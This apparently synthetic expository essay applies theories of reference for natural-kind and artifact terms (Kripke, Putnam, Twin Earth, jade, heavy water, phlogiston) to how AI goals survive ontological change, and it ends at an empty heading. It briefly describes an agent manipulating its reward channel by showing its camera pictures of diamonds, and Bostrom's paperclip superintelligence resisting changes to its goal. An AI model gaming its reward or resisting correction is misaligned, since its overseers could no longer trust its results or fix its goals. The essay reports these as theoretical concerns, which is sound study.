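# Natural-Kind Terms, Artifact Terms and the Stability of AI Goals

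## What does it mean for a goal to survive scientific change?

Philosophers of language distinguish natural-kind terms, such as "water", "gold" and "tiger", from artifact terms, such as "paperclip", "chair" and "screwdriver". Natural-kind terms name groupings that exist whether or not anyone has a use for them. Artifact terms name things that people make, usually for some purpose. Since the 1970s many philosophers have held that a natural-kind term can keep referring to the same kind while theories about that kind change. When David Hume asked for a glass of water in 1750, he was asking for what chemists now call H2O, although nobody then knew its composition. Philosophers disagree about whether artifact terms work the same way.

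The dispute matters for artificial intelligence because designers may give an AI system a goal about things in the world, such as clean water or a supply of paperclips. If the system later learns far more about the world than its designers knew, its goal may no longer cover what they meant.

### Goals and models of the world

An agent is a person or thing that acts to achieve a goal. The agents that decision theorists study choose their actions using a model of their surroundings. An agent's ontology is the set of things, properties and states in its model. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, treats the agent's goal as a utility function over that ontology. This function gives each state a number, with higher numbers for better states. If O₀ is the set of states in the agent's first ontology, the function gives no number to any state outside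 O₀.

Suppose a household heating system is an agent of this sort, with the goal of keeping the living room at 20 degrees. (De Blanc's own example is a region of space at a fixed temperature.) Its designers built its model on classical physics, so the model contains moving atoms, and the goal is a formula over their motion in which faster atoms mean a warmer room. The designers then replace the model with a quantum one, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Without the atoms' speeds, the system can't evaluate the formula, so it can no longer rank a warm room above a freezing one, even though its physics has improved. This is an ontological crisis, in which an agent's goal belongs to an old ontology and is not well defined in the new one. It seems obvious to a person that the room is as warm as before, because a person knows what the formula was for. The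 system has only the formula, so it can't use that purpose to work out how the goal applies in the new model.

An agent could avoid such crises by never changing its ontology, but it would be much less competent. *General agents contain world models* (2025), a theoretical paper on agents with multi-step goals, gives one reason: an agent needs a more accurate model to plan over longer sequences of sub-goals, because errors compound along the way. According to *ontology identification*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong about how to connect an AI's goal to its changing model, a real agent would probably meet the problem well before any revolution in physics, when it found a more efficient way to represent the objects it already dealt with.

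Designers might instead define the goal over the agent's own sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever the agent comes to believe about their causes. Marcus Hutter's theoretical universal agent AIXI, for example, maximises the values in a reward channel. De Blanc objects that the reward is only a proxy for the changes the designers want, and that the agent may learn to manipulate it. An agent whose goal is to receive pictures of diamonds can put pictures in front of its camera without making a diamond. So the goal has to concern things outside the agent, and someone has to specify which things.

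### Terms, extensions and kinds

Philosophers of language have long asked the same thing about words. A term is a word or phrase that applies to things, and its extension is everything it correctly applies to. In 1975 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the example of "rabbit", whose extension is the set of all rabbits. A prospector may call a lump of iron pyrites "gold" by mistake, but pyrites is still not in the extension of "gold". A goal has an extension in much the same sense, namely the things that would count towards it.

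A natural kind is a grouping, such as gold or water, whose members share a nature that does not depend on human purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) treats the chemical elements as the paradigm and contrasts them with groupings such as "culinary vegetables" and "cars manufactured in Germany", which are not arbitrary but do reflect human interests. Members of a natural kind can be made by humans, so vitamin C from a factory belongs to the same kind as vitamin C from a lemon. Natural kinds also support prediction, so a test on one sample of pure gold is a good guide to the rest. Conventionalists deny that any classification, even a scientific one, has this privileged standing. If they are right, much of the contrast between goals about gold and goals about paperclips disappears.

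An artifact kind is a group of made things, such as paperclips, whose membership usually depends on function or the maker's intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* gives the standard definition of an artifact as an object made intentionally, for a purpose, by modifying some material. Wood shavings do not qualify because the carver did not intend to make them, and a stick thrown for a dog does not qualify because nobody has modified it. Some cases are unclear, such as a stone used as a hammer, which gradually wears rounder without any single blow obviously making it an artifact. Paperclips are a clear case, and the paper *Produced to Use* lists "paperclip" with "screwdriver" and "computer" as words that characterise objects by their function.

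### Two accounts of reference

Descriptivism is the view that a term refers to whatever fits the description that its users associate with it. Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell gave classic versions of it for proper names. For "gold", the description might be "heavy yellow metal that does not rust". The view explains how people clear up confusion: a speaker who has to say which Boris she means will offer a description, such as "the former Prime Minister". But people often have no description that picks out the right thing. *Reference* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives Saul Kripke's example of the name "Feynman". Many people know only that Feynman was a physicist, which is true of thousands of others, yet when they ask who Feynman is, they are asking about Feynman. Descriptivism also makes a goal depend on the accuracy of the description. If the description of water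 had included "an element", then the discovery that water is a compound would have left a water-collecting agent with nothing to collect.

The causal-historical theory is the view that a term refers through an initial naming of samples and a chain of later uses, not through a description. Each later speaker borrows the reference from earlier ones and need not know anything that singles the thing out. Kripke and Putnam extended this picture to natural kinds. Early speakers apply "water" to the stuff in their lakes and rivers, and the word covers whatever has the same nature as that stuff, even if nobody yet knows what that nature is. This is a form of externalism, the view that what a term refers to depends partly on the world and the community, not only on what the speaker has in mind. Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment, about a planet where a different compound fills the lakes, is the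 most famous argument for it. The theory gives an agent's goal some continuity, because a false belief about the composition of water does not change which stuff the goal concerns. But it requires that the samples share a nature, and it is not clear what nature paperclips share apart from what people do with them.

### Wording, extension and behaviour

When an agent's beliefs change, the wording of its goal, the goal's extension, or the agent's behaviour might stay the same. One of these can easily stay the same while another changes.

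The diamond maximizer in *ontology identification* is an imaginary agent whose goal stops referring to what its programmers meant, even though nobody changes its wording. Its task is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, which seems to have a crisp definition: carbon in which each atom bonds to four other carbon atoms. The programmers know atomic physics but no nuclear physics, and they build an agent that can consider only hypotheses in which atoms are basic. Its model represents a carbon atom as a token with the number 6, and its goal counts the 6s bonded to exactly four other 6s. Then the agent receives evidence of nuclei and quantum effects. The simplest atomic hypothesis that still fits the evidence is that an enormous computer made of classical atoms simulates a quantum world and controls the images that reach the agent's camera. The agent then tries to increase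 the amount of diamond in the supposed universe outside that computer. The diamonds its programmers had in mind no longer count, and it is not obvious what the agent would do.

Rewording a goal can also leave its extension unchanged. An agent that collects water may learn chemistry, restate its goal as collecting H2O and go on collecting the same stuff from the same lakes. Common sense suggests that the diamond maximizer should likewise read "carbon atom" as "nucleus with six protons". The entry calls this step utility rebinding and presents finding a general formula for it as an open problem.

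Behaviour is a poor guide to whether a goal has changed. A gold prospector who learns to test for pyrites will throw away lumps he used to keep, but his goal still covers what it covered before, and he has become better at pursuing it. A goal can also change without any change in behaviour. A jade buyer who has only ever visited one mine will make the same purchases whether her goal covers one mineral or two, until a mine producing the other mineral opens.

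Extension is therefore the main thing to track, but only the boundary between what would count and what would not needs to stay fixed. Factories keep adding to the set of existing paperclips without changing anyone's goal. A goal is fragile if it loses its object, becomes ambiguous or comes to cover different things when the agent's beliefs change.

Scientific change can affect a kind in several ways, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a standard case of each:

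- Redescription gives a kind a deeper description, as when chemists found that water is H2O.
- Splitting shows that a supposed kind is really several kinds: the word "jade" covers two distinct minerals, jadeite and nephrite.
- Elimination shows that a supposed kind does not exist, as with phlogiston, the substance that chemists before Lavoisier thought burning bodies gave off.

An agent with the goal of storing phlogiston has nothing to store, because phlogiston does not exist. An agent that hoards jade can treat jadeite and nephrite alike or prefer one of them, and its original goal may not settle the choice. Even redescribing a kind in a more detailed theory can create a small ambiguity. Once the diamond maximizer has a theory of nuclei, it can distinguish carbon-14 from carbon-12, which has two fewer neutrons, and ask whether diamond made of carbon-14 counts. That question never came up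 while atoms were the smallest things in its model.

### Paperclips and the orthogonality thesis

One of the best-known goals in the literature on AI risk concerns an artifact. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose sole goal is to manufacture as many paperclips as possible. By superintelligence he meant an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. The machine would resist any attempt to change its goal, and it would turn first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom offered the goal as a completely arbitrary example, and suggested that programmers might create such a machine by mistake.

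In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) called the general claim behind the example the orthogonality thesis. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, so the thesis leaves open whether a paperclip maximiser would be wise or fully rational. Bostrom allows for some weak constraints. A very simple system may lack the memory for complex motivations, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns what is possible in principle and does not imply that engineers could easily give a machine any goal they liked.

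Bostrom also argues that a capable agent has reason to protect its final goals, because an agent that stops wanting paperclips will probably make fewer of them. This argument covers changes that the agent could foresee and prevent. In an ontological crisis, however, the agent's own learning removes or blurs what the goal was about, without anyone setting out to change the goal. Bostrom applies his thesis especially to extremely intelligent agents, which can be expected to learn more than less intelligent ones.

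His other examples are not all exposed to this danger in the same way. He suggests that an AI might calculate the decimal places of pi or count the grains of sand on Boracay. No discovery in physics could change the digits of pi. Grains of sand and paperclips are both lumps of matter, but only paperclips are what they are because people make and use them. Does that dependence make a goal about artifacts more or less vulnerable to scientific change than a goal about natural kinds?

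Defining a goal with an artifact term like "paperclip" arguably makes it more fragile. On the philosopher Amie Thomasson's account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, something is a paperclip only if it results from a largely successful intention to make one, by someone whose idea of a paperclip largely matches that of earlier makers. Whether something is a paperclip therefore depends on facts about minds and traditions, whereas whether something is gold depends on its atoms having 79 protons. An agent whose new ontology contains only particles or fields may have no concept of makers or intentions. If it fills a distant region of space with bent wire that nobody will ever use, it is also unclear what determines whether the wire counts as paperclips.

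The opposing view is that the paperclip goal is more stable for the same reason. Mineralogists showed that jade was two minerals by examining its composition. But a paperclip isn't defined by its composition, and steel and plastic ones already both count, so no study of what paperclips are made of could split the kind or show it to be empty. If physicists one day replace quantum fields with something deeper, bent wire will still hold sheets of paper together. On this view, goals about gold and water are the vulnerable ones, because they depend on a hidden nature that a later theory may redescribe, split or eliminate.

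## How do natural-kind terms keep their reference when theories change?

Goals about gold and water look vulnerable because a later theory may describe the hidden nature of these substances quite differently. The danger looked worse under an idea popular in the 1960s, that the meanings and referents of words change whenever beliefs change. If so, chemists who came to think of water as a compound had in effect started talking about something else, and an agent's goal about water would lapse each time its understanding of chemistry improved. According to Floyd (2010), in *Putnam's "The Meaning of 'Meaning'"*, Putnam developed his account of reference partly as a reply to this idea. Kripke (1980), in *Naming and Necessity*, reached a similar account from questions about what could and could not have been otherwise. On both accounts, what a kind's name refers to depends mainly on samples of the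 kind, not on people's theories about it.

### Naming samples and passing the name on

Kripke imagines a ceremony, which he admits is somewhat artificial, in which people name gold for the first time. Someone points to a pile of lumps and declares that gold is the substance found in those items, or at least in almost all of them. The speaker doesn't need a theory of gold, as long as he is right that the lumps are mostly of one kind. Because he says "almost all", the pile can include a few lumps of pyrites, which people will later reject as never having been gold.

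Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, describes the same sort of act with a glass of liquid. A speaker points to the glass and says that this liquid is called water. She assumes it is the same liquid as most of what her community has been calling "water", and she does not intend her definition to stand if the glass contains gin.

People usually pick out their samples by some obvious feature, such as the yellow colour of gold. Kripke insists that such a feature fixes the reference of the word without giving its meaning. His clearest case is heat. People first identified heat as whatever causes a certain sensation in them, but "heat" doesn't mean "whatever causes this sensation", because there could have been heat on a planet where no creature could feel it. People use the feature only to point at the thing, and they may later find that they were wrong about the feature.

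After something is named, speakers pass the name along a chain. In Kripke's example, a baby's parents use its name with their friends, the friends use it with others, and someone far down the chain can talk about the child without having met it. The word "gold" spreads in the same way, so many people who have seen little or no gold can still refer to it. Speakers in the chain can know very little about what they refer to, like the people who have to ask who Feynman is.

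The last stage may come centuries later, when somebody finds out what the samples have in common. On this account, the chemists who worked out that water is H2O discovered what people had been talking about all along, rather than giving the word a new definition.

### The same-liquid condition

Putnam puts the account into a formula. He writes "sameL" for the relation of being the same liquid. Two things stand in this relation if both are liquids and they agree in their important physical properties. Then:

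x is water if and only if x bears sameL to the stuff that we call "water" in the actual world.

People can use this condition for centuries without knowing what it requires, since it may take any amount of research to establish whether two samples are the same liquid. Everyday tests, such as looking, tasting and boiling, only help people identify the local liquid, and anything else is water only if it is the same liquid. *Meaning and Reference* (Putnam, 1973), an earlier and shorter version of the argument, describes such tests as a way of "pointing out a standard".

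The words "in the actual world" introduce the idea of rigid designation. A possible world is a way things might have gone, and a rigid designator is an expression that picks out the same thing in every possible world where it picks out anything. In Kripke's example, "Nixon" is rigid because nobody else could have been Nixon, but "the US President in 1970" is not, because Hubert Humphrey might have won the election.

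Putnam applies this to "water" by comparing two readings of the word. Imagine a possible world in which the rivers hold some other liquid that looks and tastes the same:

- On the world-relative reading, water in any world is whatever people there point to when they say "water", so in the imagined world water is the other liquid.
- On the rigid reading, water in any world is whatever matches the stuff in our own rivers, so the imagined world has no water in its rivers.

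Putnam and Kripke both accept the rigid reading. On this reading, if water is H2O, it could not have been anything else, even though people had to discover this by experiment and might one day find evidence against it.

Not everyone thinks that the arguments go this far. Koslicki (2008), in *Natural Kinds and Natural Kind Terms*, holds that they show only that "water" and "tiger" are not shorthand for descriptions, which leaves open whether such words are rigid. But she agrees that this is enough to set them apart from a word like "janitor". It would be bizarre, she says, to define janitors as whatever is of the same kind as our local janitors and then wait to be surprised by what janitors have in common. (Putnam thought that the names of artifacts, such as "pencil", behave more like "water" than this contrast might suggest.)

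### Twin Earth

In his Twin Earth argument, Putnam imagines a planet almost exactly like Earth, where some people even speak English. But the liquid they call "water" is a compound with a long formula, which he abbreviates to XYZ, rather than H2O. At normal temperatures and pressures nobody can tell XYZ from water. It quenches thirst, fills the oceans and falls as rain. Visitors from Earth would at first assume that "water" meant the same on both planets. Once they had analysed the liquid, they would report that on Twin Earth the word means XYZ.

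Putnam then moves the story back to 1750, when nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. Oscar1 lives on Earth and his counterpart Oscar2 lives on Twin Earth. They have the same beliefs about the stuff they call "water", and Putnam allows that they may match in every feeling and thought. He holds that Oscar1's word still applied only to H2O and Oscar2's only to XYZ, just as in 1950, because each man's word covered whatever was the same liquid as the samples around him. The two men were in the same psychological state but referred to different things, so what a speaker has in mind does not by itself determine what his words refer to. As Putnam puts it, "'meanings' just ain't in the head".

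Several philosophers have replied that in 1750 the word "water" covered the liquids on both planets, and that it came to cover only one of them when chemists learned more. Raatikainen (2020), in *In Defense of Semantic Externalism*, collects versions of this reply and argues against it. He objects that it makes the extension of "water" change when the composition of water became known, whereas it is more plausible that people simply learned something about water. This objection is not very strong, since it comes close to assuming the stability in dispute. He also reports a variant, due to Kim Sterelny, in which XYZ would poison us and H2O would poison the people of Twin Earth. In that case, few would say that our word for what we drink had ever covered XYZ.

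Putnam's best evidence is that Archimedes asked whether a thing could pass all the usual tests for gold and still not be gold. The question would have made no sense if the Greek word had covered whatever passed the tests. The case shows that at least one person used a kind term the way Putnam describes long before there was a theory of chemical elements. It doesn't show that everyone in 1750 used "water" that way. Putnam's own verdict also depends on which samples are found on Earth. If H2O and XYZ had both been plentiful here, he says, it would have been correct to speak of two kinds of water.

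### Elms, beeches and experts

In the story of the two Oscars, nobody knows the difference between the liquids, but more often somebody can tell the kinds apart. Putnam says that he can't tell an elm from a beech, and that his concepts of the two trees are exactly the same. Yet when he says "elm" he refers to elms and not to beeches. To show that nothing in his head makes the difference, he imagines a Twin Earth on which people have switched the two words. His molecule-for-molecule duplicate there uses "elm" to refer to beeches. This case also avoids a problem with the Oscars, who can't be exact duplicates if each has been drinking the local liquid, because their bodies must contain different liquids.

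Putnam explains such cases by a division of linguistic labour. Some people wear gold rings, some sell them, and some can test whether a ring is really gold. Everyone who cares about gold needs the word, but only a few need to know the test, because the others can rely on them. He compares such words to a steamship, which takes many people to operate, rather than a hammer, which takes one. Before the rise of chemistry, speakers had no experts to rely on for "water", and he thinks they still have none for "chair".

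It is less clear whether present experts settle a word's reference or only help people find the right things. Putnam thinks we could hardly use the word "elm" if nobody could recognise elms. Raatikainen disagrees on this point and holds, with Kripke, that reference depends on the earlier users from whom a speaker borrowed the word. On this view, a community that lost all its botanists would still be talking about elms, even though it could not tell them from beeches. That makes reference more stable, because a word can keep referring to a thing after people lose their knowledge of it.

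### Mistakes about gold

People can also be wrong about a kind and still refer to it. Immanuel Kant wrote that "gold is a yellow metal" is true by virtue of the concept of gold, so nobody needs experience to know it. Kripke replies by imagining that gold is actually blue and only looks yellow because of peculiar properties of the air around the mines of South Africa and Russia. If people found this out, newspapers would report that gold had turned out to be blue, not that there was no gold. Conversely, if explorers found animals that looked just like tigers but were reptiles inside, we would conclude that they were not tigers.

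Kripke makes two claims about the atomic number of gold that are easy to confuse. The first, about what people might discover, is that gold could turn out not to have atomic number 79, because the whole theory of protons and atomic numbers could prove false. The second, about what could have been the case given that the theory is true, is that if gold does have atomic number 79, nothing without that number could be gold. Suppose the mountains that in fact contain gold had contained pyrites, a compound, instead. Kripke denies that gold would then have been a compound. In his view, the mountains would have contained no gold, only something that looked like it.

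The claim about what people might find out is more useful for designing goals. If samples fix what "gold" refers to, an agent's goal about gold could still be about the same metal if atomic theory turned out to be wrong, because the samples connect the goal to the metal. A designer who writes "the element with atomic number 79" for precision loses this protection, because the goal then depends on a description again.

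Putnam thinks it is fair to judge older speakers by a modern theory. He imagines a piece of metal that Archimedes would have called gold, using the best tests of his time, but that modern tests exclude. In his view, Archimedes would have been wrong, and we can say so because we have the better theory. He adds that under some conditions the piece would have behaved differently from the other metal Archimedes called gold. For example, it might have separated into two metals when melted. Archimedes could have seen this and begun to doubt that the piece was gold, without learning any modern chemistry.

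All this presupposes realism about science, the view that later theories usually give better descriptions of the same things that earlier theories were about. Putnam accepts this and argues that a strong anti-realist should stop talking about extensions altogether. His account offers little reassurance to a reader who doubts that Greek metallurgy and modern chemistry are about the same things.

### Essence and interest

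Hacking (2007), in *Putnam's Theory of Natural Kinds and Their Names Is Not the Same as Kripke's*, argues that the two men held quite different theories, although philosophers often speak of a single "Kripke–Putnam theory". He suggests that two words separate them: "essence for Kripke, and interest for Putnam". Putnam himself encouraged the idea of a single theory in 1975. He described "water" as partly indexical, meaning that it works a little like "here" or "I" and refers to stuff like the water around here. He thought that this and Kripke's talk of rigid designation were two ways of making the same point.

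Kripke holds that scientists discover properties that belong to a substance's nature, and that the substance has them in every possible world. Putnam's formula refers to "important" physical properties, and he says that importance is relative to interests. A liquid's composition is normally what matters, but someone who drinks and washes with XYZ may sometimes call it water. Hacking quotes a later remark of Putnam's about iron, which naturally occurs as a mixture of isotopes (atoms of one element with different numbers of neutrons). Asked whether a sample of a single isotope is the same substance as ordinary iron, Putnam replied that it may depend on our interests, and added that this is the sort of talk Kripke hates.

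Hacking's own example is aqua regia, a mixture of nitric and hydrochloric acid that dissolves gold, which neither acid does alone. A strict essentialist will say that a mixture with no exact proportions is not a natural kind. But the alchemists cared about dissolving gold, and Hacking argues that for them any mixture that did so was the same liquid. On his reading, the name "aqua regia" was introduced and passed on much as "gold" was, whether or not it names a natural kind.

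Putnam also moved away from Kripke. Hacking reports that by 1990 Putnam had rejected any necessity stronger than physical necessity and thought it made no sense to ask what water must be in all possible worlds. Hacking thinks the Twin Earth argument survives this change, since it needs only a distant planet in our own universe. *Externalism without Essentialism*, a later paper, argues that it does not, because Putnam cannot support his verdict on Twin Earth once he has given up Kripke's essences. This criticism has some merit. If interests decide which properties count, a farmer in 1750 who used water only for drinking and washing had no obvious reason to exclude XYZ. Putnam can answer that people normally care what a liquid consists of, but this may not be true of everyone.

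The disagreement affects how much a goal leaves open. On Kripke's account, once the samples are chosen, the world settles what else counts. On Putnam's, somebody's interests have a share in the decision. A reservoir manager will accept river water with salts dissolved in it, while a chemist who asks for water may want it pure. Pointing at the river doesn't say which of them is asking. (Philosophers discuss a more general form of this difficulty as the "qua problem": any sample belongs to several kinds at once.)

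### An agent that collects water

Suppose an agent has the goal of filling a reservoir with water. Its model of the world contains rivers, rain and various liquids, but no molecules or elements. Its designers specify the goal using samples, telling the agent to collect whatever is the same liquid as most of what flows in these rivers and falls in this rain. They also give it rough tests. The liquid should be clear once any mud has settled, have no smell, and freeze on a cold night.

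These tests work fairly well, but the agent makes two mistakes. It adds some barrels of a colourless industrial liquid that passes every test, and it ignores a nearby spring because the water smells of sulphur. Then it learns chemistry. When it passes an electric current through samples from the rivers and the rain, each sample gives two volumes of hydrogen to one of oxygen. The liquid from the barrels gives a different result. The spring contains the same liquid as the rivers, with a little gas dissolved in it. The agent works out that the shared nature of its samples is H2O, so it removes the barrel liquid from the reservoir, filters the spring water and adds that too.

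The agent's model, tests and behaviour have all changed, but what counts as water has not. The spring always held water and the barrels never did, so the agent's goal was well defined before it knew any chemistry.

An agent with the goal of collecting any clear, odourless liquid that freezes on cold nights would keep collecting the barrels after learning the same chemistry. Its goal would also stay fixed, but it was never about water. If an agent with the sample-based goal travelled to Twin Earth, it would at first fill its tanks with XYZ, then analyse the liquid and pour it out.

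Rigidity matters in practice because an agent that plans has to compare possible futures. Suppose it could easily replace the contents of every river with some other liquid, and people would go on calling the new liquid "water". On the world-relative reading, this future would contain plenty of water, and the agent might well choose it, but on the rigid reading it would contain hardly any. The goal works as the designers intended only if the standard for water remains the liquid they actually pointed at.

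The goal carries over smoothly partly because the samples shared one nature. It also helps that the designers built an open question into the goal, which liquids are the same as these, before the agent could answer it. The diamond maximizer's goal contains no such question. It counts tokens bearing the number 6 and doesn't specify what the tokens were supposed to stand for.

Even if a goal includes samples, the agent has to find those samples again in its new model. This is easy after a course in chemistry, because the new model still contains rivers. If the new model contained only quantum fields, the agent would first have to work out which part of it was the river. That is a smaller task than translating every concept the agent has, but it is the same sort of task. Neither Kripke nor Putnam explains how to do it, since human speakers always know which thing is the river.

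## When does a discovery unsettle what a natural-kind term refers to?

An agent that collects water has an easy task because everything its designers point at has the same nature, and no other common liquid is similar enough to raise a doubt. Many other kinds are harder. The samples may share several natures or fall into two groups, and a supposed kind may turn out to have no samples at all. In some of these cases, scientists can finish their investigation and still not know what the old word referred to.

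### One sample, many kinds

Anyone who points at a glass of water also points at a liquid and at a compound of hydrogen. *Reference, Truth, and Biological Kinds*, a paper about words such as "gene", uses this example to explain the qua problem ("qua" is Latin for "as"). Pointing alone doesn't show whether the speaker means to name the stuff as water, as a liquid or as a hydrogen compound. Suppose designers point at a river and tell an agent to collect more of that kind. The agent could fill a reservoir with olive oil without breaking the instruction, because olive oil is also a liquid and contains hydrogen.

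LaPorte (2004), in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, argues that a little description is enough to settle which kind a name refers to. When Henry Fairfield Osborn published the name *Tyrannosaurus rex* in 1905, he specified that it named the species of a certain fossil. The animal was also a dinosaur and a big thing, but neither dinosaurs nor big things are a species, so the name could not refer to either group. Biologists still name species this way, by keeping one specimen, sometimes only a piece of a skeleton, and applying the name to whatever species it belonged to. Raatikainen, in *Natural Kind Terms Again*, adds that this is not a return to descriptivism, because the word "species" does not single out any particular species and people who pick up the name later need not know that it names a species.

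This works for Osborn because he said what he was naming, but the people who first had a word for water left no such statement. Category words can be unclear too. Biologists define "species" in several ways, for example by interbreeding or by ecological role, and two definitions may put the same fossil in groups of different sizes.

Stanford and Kitcher (2000), in *Refining the Causal Theory of Reference for Natural Kind Terms*, give a fuller account of how speakers introduce a word. The speakers have a range of samples and a range of foils, which are things they want the word to exclude. They know some properties that every sample has, and each foil lacks at least one of them. They guess that some inner constitution helps cause all of these properties in all of the samples. If the guess is right, the word refers to everything with the constitution that does this in the samples and is absent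 from the foils. If the guess is wrong, the word may refer to nothing.

Designers could use this account to write a better instruction. They could give the agent samples of river water and rain, with olive oil and pure alcohol as foils, and mention that the samples are clear, put out fires and freeze on a cold night. The foils are also liquids that contain hydrogen, so neither property can be the shared nature, which leaves H2O as the obvious candidate. But designers can only exclude substances they think of, so they can't use foils to exclude one that nobody has discovered.

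### Jade, mass and elephants

Chinese speakers first applied their word for jade to nephrite. Later they came across jadeite, which looks similar but has a different microstructure. Metapsychology's review of LaPorte's *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* compares these speakers to Putnam's visitors to Twin Earth. If Putnam was right that the liquid there is not water, Chinese speakers should have said that the new stone was not jade. They decided that it was jade after a period of debate and uncertainty.

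LaPorte does not think they made a mistake, because he thinks a word like "jade" is vague before such a discovery. The samples belong to more than one kind that the word could plausibly name. Every early piece of jade was nephrite, and it was also tough, fine-grained stone that took a polish. Nothing speakers had said or done settled which of these kinds the word named, so they could make it more precise in either direction. He thinks scientists often make a word more precise in this way when they seem to discover what a kind really is. Gem names illustrate both choices. "Topaz" at first applied only to a yellow stone, and it now also covers blue stones of basically the same composition. Rubies and sapphires are both corundum, but people kept separate names for the red stones and the blue ones.

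Stanford and Kitcher's account seems to give a different answer for jade. If all the early samples were nephrite, then nephrite's constitution explained their look and toughness, and jadeite doesn't have that constitution. Anyone who accepts this has to say either that Chinese speakers misapplied their own word or that they changed its meaning. The second option is quite plausible, and in practice it comes close to LaPorte's view. How much the speakers knew also matters, because chemists did not separate the two minerals until the 1860s, and people who accepted jadeite before then may have underestimated the difference.

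Suppose an agent's goal is to hoard jade, and its designers gave it only nephrite as samples. When it finds jadeite, it might try to find out by testing whether jadeite is jade, and go on testing stones for years. If LaPorte is right, this is a waste of time, because the agent already knows everything relevant about both minerals. It has to choose between hoarding nephrite alone and hoarding both, or ask somebody.

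Raatikainen describes a related idea, the philosopher Hartry Field's notion of partial reference. Physicists now distinguish relativistic mass, which increases with speed, from proper mass, which does not. Field held that there is no fact about which of these Newton meant by "mass", and that Newton's word partially referred to both. At everyday speeds the ambiguity makes almost no difference. But an agent with the goal of increasing a metal ball's mass could succeed by making the ball go faster if "mass" meant relativistic mass, and would have to add metal if it meant proper mass.

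A split can also change a goal without changing the word's extension. Biologists long treated African elephants as a single species. Around 2010, genetic studies led them to recognize two, the bush elephant and the forest elephant, which Raatikainen says are as distinct from each other as the Asian elephant and the woolly mammoth. Every animal that was an African elephant still is one. But an agent trying to save the species could once have succeeded by protecting only savanna elephants, whereas now the same strategy would let one of two species die out.

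### Heavy water

Ordinary hydrogen atoms have no neutrons. In 1932 Harold Urey and two colleagues reported deuterium, an isotope with one neutron. Chemists call water that contains deuterium in place of ordinary hydrogen "heavy water", and they count it as a kind of water even though it freezes at nearly 4 degrees Celsius and an animal that drank nothing else would eventually die.

LaPorte argues that chemists could have decided not to count heavy water (deuterium oxide) as water. He imagines a planet, Deuterium Earth, with an ocean of deuterium oxide. People might have named this liquid "dwater" and classed it as a different substance from water. On his view, chemists made a vague word more precise when they counted heavy water as water, rather than discovering that it is water.

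Massimi (2012), in *Dwatery ocean*, replies that the two options were not equally good. Natural hydrogen contains only about 150 deuterium atoms per million hydrogen atoms, and making one unit of heavy water takes at least 8,000 units of ordinary water, so nobody on Earth could have come across a lake of heavy water and named it. Chemists also classify elements by atomic number, which is the same for deuterium and ordinary hydrogen. Finally, the name of a kind should support predictions from one sample to the next. Massimi argues that "dwater" would do so only if its users assumed that the composition D2O determines what counts as dwater. Putnam makes this sort of assumption, so LaPorte's alternative would depend on the account he is attacking.

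Massimi gives good reasons for the chemists' choice, but they do not show that the samples had already settled the matter. Paul Needham, whom Massimi discusses, would classify substances by their thermodynamic behaviour rather than their microstructure, which would make heavy water a separate substance. Massimi also accepts that LaPorte's argument is more successful in biology, where rival schools classify the same organisms differently. One of LaPorte's main examples is the sentence "Whales are mammals, not fish". He thinks it was neither clearly true nor clearly false in earlier speakers' language, and that biologists made it true by refining the words. If he is right, an agent told in 1700 to count the fish in the sea would have had no settled answer about whether to include whales.

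The agent with the reservoir can ignore the traces of deuterium in a river, but suppose someone offers it a tanker of pure heavy water. Its instructions are to collect whatever is the same liquid as the samples, and chemists and Needham would give it different advice. The intended use would settle the matter. The agent should refuse the tanker if the water is for drinking, but can accept it if the water is for putting out fires.

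Impurities raise a similar problem. Putnam suggested that something could contain up to about 20 per cent other matter and still be water. LaPorte objected that the Great Salt Lake contains 28 per cent other matter, which is more than a jellyfish, a tomato or a human baby contains. Any limit high enough to count the lake as water would therefore count all three as water too.

### Phlogiston

With jade and heavy water, the agent has something to collect. But phlogiston does not exist, so no chemist ever had a sample of it. Chemists introduced the word by describing what the substance was supposed to do. In Stanford and Kitcher's terms, they wrongly guessed that wood, oil and other things burn because of a common constituent.

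The word "phlogiston" refers to nothing, but explaining why is harder than it looks. If it named whatever is responsible for burning, it would arguably name oxygen, and people who believed in phlogiston would only have been wrong about whether it enters or leaves a burning body. Iikawa and Sasaki, in *Temporal Externalist Descriptivism on Natural Kind Terms*, report the philosopher Stathis Psillos's answer that a term refers to something only if that thing fits the term's core causal description, the one that is supposed to explain the thing's other properties. Phlogiston was supposed to cause burning and to leave the body as it burned. No substance does both, so on his view the word refers to nothing.

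This answer depends on which parts of a description belong to the core. Nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled through a "luminiferous ether". Psillos holds that they were referring to the electromagnetic field, because the core of their description was that the ether carried light. Others would say that the ether turned out not to exist. Iikawa and Sasaki acknowledge that the choice of core is debatable. Some philosophers of chemistry think even "phlogiston" might have survived if chemists had later used it for the electrons that some substances give up easily.

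Samples can allow a term to refer even when the theory behind it is false. Joseph Priestley believed in phlogiston and called a gas he had isolated "dephlogisticated air". Taken literally, the name means air without phlogiston, a substance that does not exist. Raatikainen holds that Priestley was still referring to oxygen, which is plausible because he had a sample of the gas. Antoine Lavoisier, who overthrew the phlogiston theory, coined the word "oxygen" from the Greek for "acid" and "producing" because he thought all acids contained it. He was wrong, since the element common to acids is hydrogen, but he was also referring to oxygen.

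What an agent can still pursue therefore depends on how its designers stated the goal. If its utility function only counts units of phlogiston, every possible future scores zero and the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. An agent told to store more of the gas in Priestley's jar could continue after the phlogiston theory collapsed. An agent told to store the element found in all acids would store hydrogen. If the designers wanted phlogiston only to keep their furnaces burning, an agent that knew this could supply charcoal and air instead. But it would then be pursuing the designers' reason for the goal, which they would have had to give it separately.

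### Does the theory need hidden essences?

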